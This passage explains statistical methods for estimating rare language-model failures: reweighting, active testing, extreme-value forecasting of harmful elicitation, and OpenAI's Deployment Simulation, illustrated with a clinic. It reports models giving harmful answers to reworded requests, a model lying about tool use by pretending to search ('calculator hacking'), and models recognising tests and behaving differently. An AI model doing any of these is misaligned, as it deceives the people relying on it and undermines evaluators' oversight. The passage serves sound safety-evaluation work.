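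A dataset can also contain the right question and still miss the failure when the model gives a bad answer only occasionally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Most of these requests would look safe in a dataset with one answer per request.

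### Questions that nobody could grade

Dataset builders tend to keep questions that have a clear answer and drop those that experts disagree on. If the dropped questions are harder for the model, the dataset makes the model look more reliable than it is.

Suppose the clinic collects 1,000 real questions but can grade only 700, and the model gets 35 of those wrong. The recorded failure rate is 5%. If the model got 30% of the other 300 wrong, its overall failure rate would be 12.5%. Without assuming anything about the ungraded questions, the clinic knows only that the overall rate is between 3.5% (if the model got them all right) and 33.5% (if it got them all wrong). Grading more questions of the kind that are easy to grade would not narrow this range.

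The predictor creates a similar gap once it is in use. If the clinic sends every low-scoring question to a doctor, the model never answers those questions, so they get no failure labels. A predictor retrained on the new records would learn only from questions that the old predictor accepted. If the old predictor wrongly gave low scores to all questions about kidney disease, the records would never show that the model answers them well.

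The clinic can fix this by running the model on a random sample of the rejected questions, withholding its answers from patients, and having the doctor grade them. This adds little work because the doctor is already answering those questions. Some answers will still be impossible to grade, and the clinic should report how many, since leaving them out would hide the uncertainty.

### Questions that people ask because of the predictor

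People may change what they ask once they see the predictor's scores. A nurse whose question gets a low score might reword it until the score rises. If each wording of a hard question has an independent 10% chance of being accepted by mistake, the chance that at least one of five wordings is accepted is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. In the earlier mixture of 800 easy and 200 hard questions, trying five wordings of each hard question would raise the expected number accepted from 20 to 82. If the model still fails on 40% of those accepted, the selective risk rises from 2.9% to 5.5%, although neither the model nor the predictor has changed.

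Rewording a request can also change the model's chance of failure. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 versions of each harmful request without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of the 25 versions.

Good predictions can also change which questions doctors ask. If the predictor catches most mistakes on routine questions, doctors may trust the model with harder ones. They may also stop checking answers with high scores, so fewer of the remaining mistakes enter the records. A dataset collected before the launch cannot contain these changes. The clinic could introduce the predictor in one department first, or hide the scores from a random share of users, and compare what people ask with and without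 the scores.

### Reweighting what the dataset contains

If the clinic knows how common each kind of question is in use, it can correct a dataset that has the wrong mixture. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in use and Q(x) its probability in the dataset. The estimated failure rate in use is

(1/n) Σ zᵢ × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where zᵢ is the failure label. Each failure counts for more if its input is more common in use than in the dataset, and for less if it is rarer.

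Suppose half of the 1,000 questions in the dataset are hard, compared with 20% in use. Each easy question gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each hard one 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The model fails on 10 easy questions and 200 hard ones, so the estimated failure rate is (10 × 1.6 + 200 × 0.4)/1,000 = 9.6%, which is correct for a mixture with 20% hard questions. The clinic can correct AUROC in the same way, by weighting each pair of a success and a failure by the product of their weights, which raises it from 0.79 to 0.85.

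Using two groups instead of individual questions also requires the model's failure rate within each group to be the same in the dataset as in use. If the hard exam questions are about rare diseases and the hard questions in the clinic are about drug interactions, the estimate may be wrong even though the weights are right.

Reweighting also requires Q(x) to be above zero for every input that people might use and the model might get wrong. Suppose 5% of questions in use concern pregnant patients and the dataset has none. Then there are no failure labels for these questions to reweight, and the dataset would be the same whether the model gets all of them right or all of them wrong. If the failure rate on the other 95% of questions is 9.6%, we can only conclude that the overall rate is between 9.1% and 14.1%.

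With only a few examples, the estimate is possible but unstable. If two of the 1,000 questions were about pregnancy, each would have a weight of 0.05/0.002 = 25, and a single failure would add 2.5 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

The same formula lets researchers oversample failures. Kim and colleagues started from random versions of each mathematics problem and gradually shifted towards versions that the model got wrong. If a version appears ten times as often as it would in random sampling, each of its failures gets a weight of one tenth. They also mixed in some random versions so that no weight becomes extremely large. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% would take about 10 million random trials. In their best case, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, oversampling needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to reach the same precision.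 For a Qwen model on another problem, it needed 4 to 16 times fewer, depending on how many answers went into each majority vote.

Angell and colleagues apply the idea to a model's answers instead of the questions it is asked. They sample answers from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly running the original model. The altered model must be able to produce every answer the original could, and researchers need access to the original's weights to make it.

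*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that oversampling inputs often fails to find any that trigger the rarest outputs. The estimated probability of those outputs is then zero, which looks like evidence of safety even though the search missed the failures.

### Choosing which inputs to label

Sometimes the clinic has many questions from actual use but can grade only a few. Active testing chooses the questions whose labels should most improve the clinic's estimate of the model's failure rate. It usually uses a second model, called a surrogate, to predict where the first is likely to be wrong.

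Suppose the clinic can grade 100 questions from a pool in which 20% are hard. It could grade a random sample, which would contain about 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. But the model's results on hard questions vary much more, so more of the labels should go there. Neyman allocation, a standard rule in survey sampling, divides the labels in proportion to

W_g × √(p_g(1 − p_g))

where W_g is the group's share of the pool and p_g its failure rate. This gives 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.112 for easy questions and 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.098 for hard ones, so the clinic should grade 53 easy questions and 47 hard ones. It then adds 0.8 times the easy failure rate to 0.2 times the hard one. The standard error is 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for 100 random labels. A random sample would need about 197 labels to do as well.

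In practice, the clinic has to guess the failure rates in advance. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) approximates this rule for tasks where models write free text and reports results close to those of an ideal version that uses the true variation.

Other methods choose questions one at a time. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use an estimate of the average loss that is correct on average however the questions are chosen, as long as every remaining question has some chance of selection:

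R̂ = (1/M) Σ vₘ ℓₘ, with vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1]

N is the number of questions in the pool, M the number of labels, ℓₘ the loss on the m-th question chosen, and qₘ the probability of choosing that question at that step. When the loss is the failure label, R̂ is the estimated failure rate. If every remaining question is equally likely to be chosen, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1, so the formula becomes a plain average of the losses. With 1,000 questions and 100 labels, the first question chosen gets a weight of 0.55 if its probability of being chosen was 2/1,000, twice what it would be under equal chances, and 1.90 if it was half the equal-chance probability.

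Without the weights, a sample chosen for likely failures would make the model look worse than it is. *Active Testing* (2021) warns that this selection bias does far more harm in testing than in training. The bias can also distort AUROC. If the clinic graded only hard questions, the group predictor's AUROC would be 0.50, as in the last row of the mixture table.

Berrada and colleagues tested surrogates that need little compute, learn from a few examples in the prompt and are never retrained. On four text-classification datasets, their method lowered the error of the estimated loss by a median of 32% compared with labelling randomly chosen examples. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked for a model ten times larger. In one case, a 70-billion-parameter surrogate did poorly on film reviews, which the researchers traced to the dataset's many wrong labels. Active testing may be especially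 sensitive to wrong labels, because they can make a correct prediction look like a confident mistake, and a few of these can strongly affect a small sample.

Active testing reduces the number of labels needed, but it can't add questions to the pool. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), for example, estimates the average loss over the inputs in the pool. If the pool has no questions about pregnancy, even a perfect estimate won't show how well the system answers them.

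### Forecasting rare behavior from the worst cases

The rule of three uses only the fact that no failures occurred. A test can reveal more if it shows how close each question came to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a question's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that it produces a particular behavior. A question with a p of 0.001 will usually get a safe answer, but it is much more worrying than one with a p of 0.000001.

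Jones and colleagues rank the test questions by p and forecast how high it will be for the worst question in a much larger set. They first convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line. If ψ(n) is the score that only one question in n exceeds, then for large n

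ln(1/n) = aψ(n) + b

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. The table gives a simplified example with a line through two points from a test of 1,000 questions.

| Share of questions at or above this level | Elicitation probability | Score ψ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | −2.22 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | −1.93 | Test |
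| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | −1.64 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | −1.36 | Forecast |

The worst of 100,000 questions would have roughly a 2% chance of producing the behavior, although no question in the test had a chance much above 0.1%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of these forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a risk needs attention, but it leaves a lot of room for error if a developer has set a strict limit.

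Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the chance of any harmful answer. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But they divided the rewordings at random, so most of the 309 original requests probably had versions in both parts. This makes the result weak evidence about new kinds of requests.

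The method assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. It can extrapolate from 1,000 questions to 100,000 of the same kind, but it can't account for a new topic or for users who adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues did not study either. The straight line may also be wrong if the test is too small to reach the part of the distribution where the worst questions lie.

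Researchers can also estimate the probability of a rare behavior in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) look for prompts that make a model write extremely long or repetitive answers. They keep the prompts with the most extreme results, generate similar ones, and repeat. If the top 10% pass at each of three stages and 30% of the final prompts reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. However, the prompts come from a procedure that selects tokens with the help of another model, not from users. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are reference values for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in use.

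### Deployment Simulation

A developer can use past inputs to avoid much of the guesswork about future ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation, which takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the model's last reply, and has a new model write a replacement. Automated graders then count how often the new replies show each kind of undesired behavior, such as lying about tool use or producing forbidden sexual content. After the release, OpenAI applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

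Deployment Simulation forecasts rates of undesired behavior, not individual errors, so the clinic can't use it to decide which questions to send to a doctor. Those behaviors are also narrower than wrong answers in general. For example, a wrong drug dose given without deception may not fall into any of the categories.

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026, covering 20 kinds of behavior (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as large. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast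 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

The researchers also compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused bad behavior before. The table shows how often each correctly predicted whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common. The rows for GPT-5.4 are counts of the results that Williams and colleagues list.

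| Changes between one model and the next | Deployment Simulation | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All changes, three releases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Changes by a factor of at least 1.5, three releases | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| All changes, GPT-5.4 only | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Changes by a factor of at least 1.5, GPT-5.4 only | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The widely reported accuracy of 92% comes from the second row, while accuracy on the difficult prompts was 54%. GPT-5.4 is the fairest test because it was the only model for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the results. They revised those forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

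An even simpler baseline assumes that each behavior's rate will be the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this baseline on 11 of 20 behaviors but was not better on average. It beat the baseline on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which a developer can't know beforehand without a test of this kind.

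Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and real use, such as tools that responded differently, rather than from changes in what people asked. Williams and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own users as well as from the previous model's users. If the simulation had matched real use perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging evidence that past questions can stand in for future ones, at least when one model replaces a similar one. The evidence is weaker for a release that gives users abilities they have never had.

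The replayed conversations are also harder to recognize as tests than ordinary evaluations are, which matters because models often recognize when they are being tested and may behave differently. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all of those from standard evaluations.

But the method still has all four gaps. Past conversations may not include the topics that people will ask about next. OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends other tests for those. The check after GPT-5.4's release covered about 700,000 messages, so by the rule of three, a behavior that never appeared in it could still occur as often as once in 233,000 messages. The study also left out conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons, and conversations from business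 customers and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. A clinic whose doctors attach laboratory results would find little of its work in the sample. The simulation replaces only one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model or change their later questions.

Accuracy here means agreement between two measurements by the same graders. If a grader overlooks a certain kind of deception before the release, it will probably overlook it afterwards too, and the forecast will still look accurate.

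Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with the private conversations to 2.44 with WildChat. The clinic, however, can keep its own past questions and run a new model on them before switching. If doctors grade a random sample of the new answers, each grade is a failure label for the new model on a real question. The clinic could use these labels to train and test a failure predictor, which it couldn't do with OpenAI's published rates.
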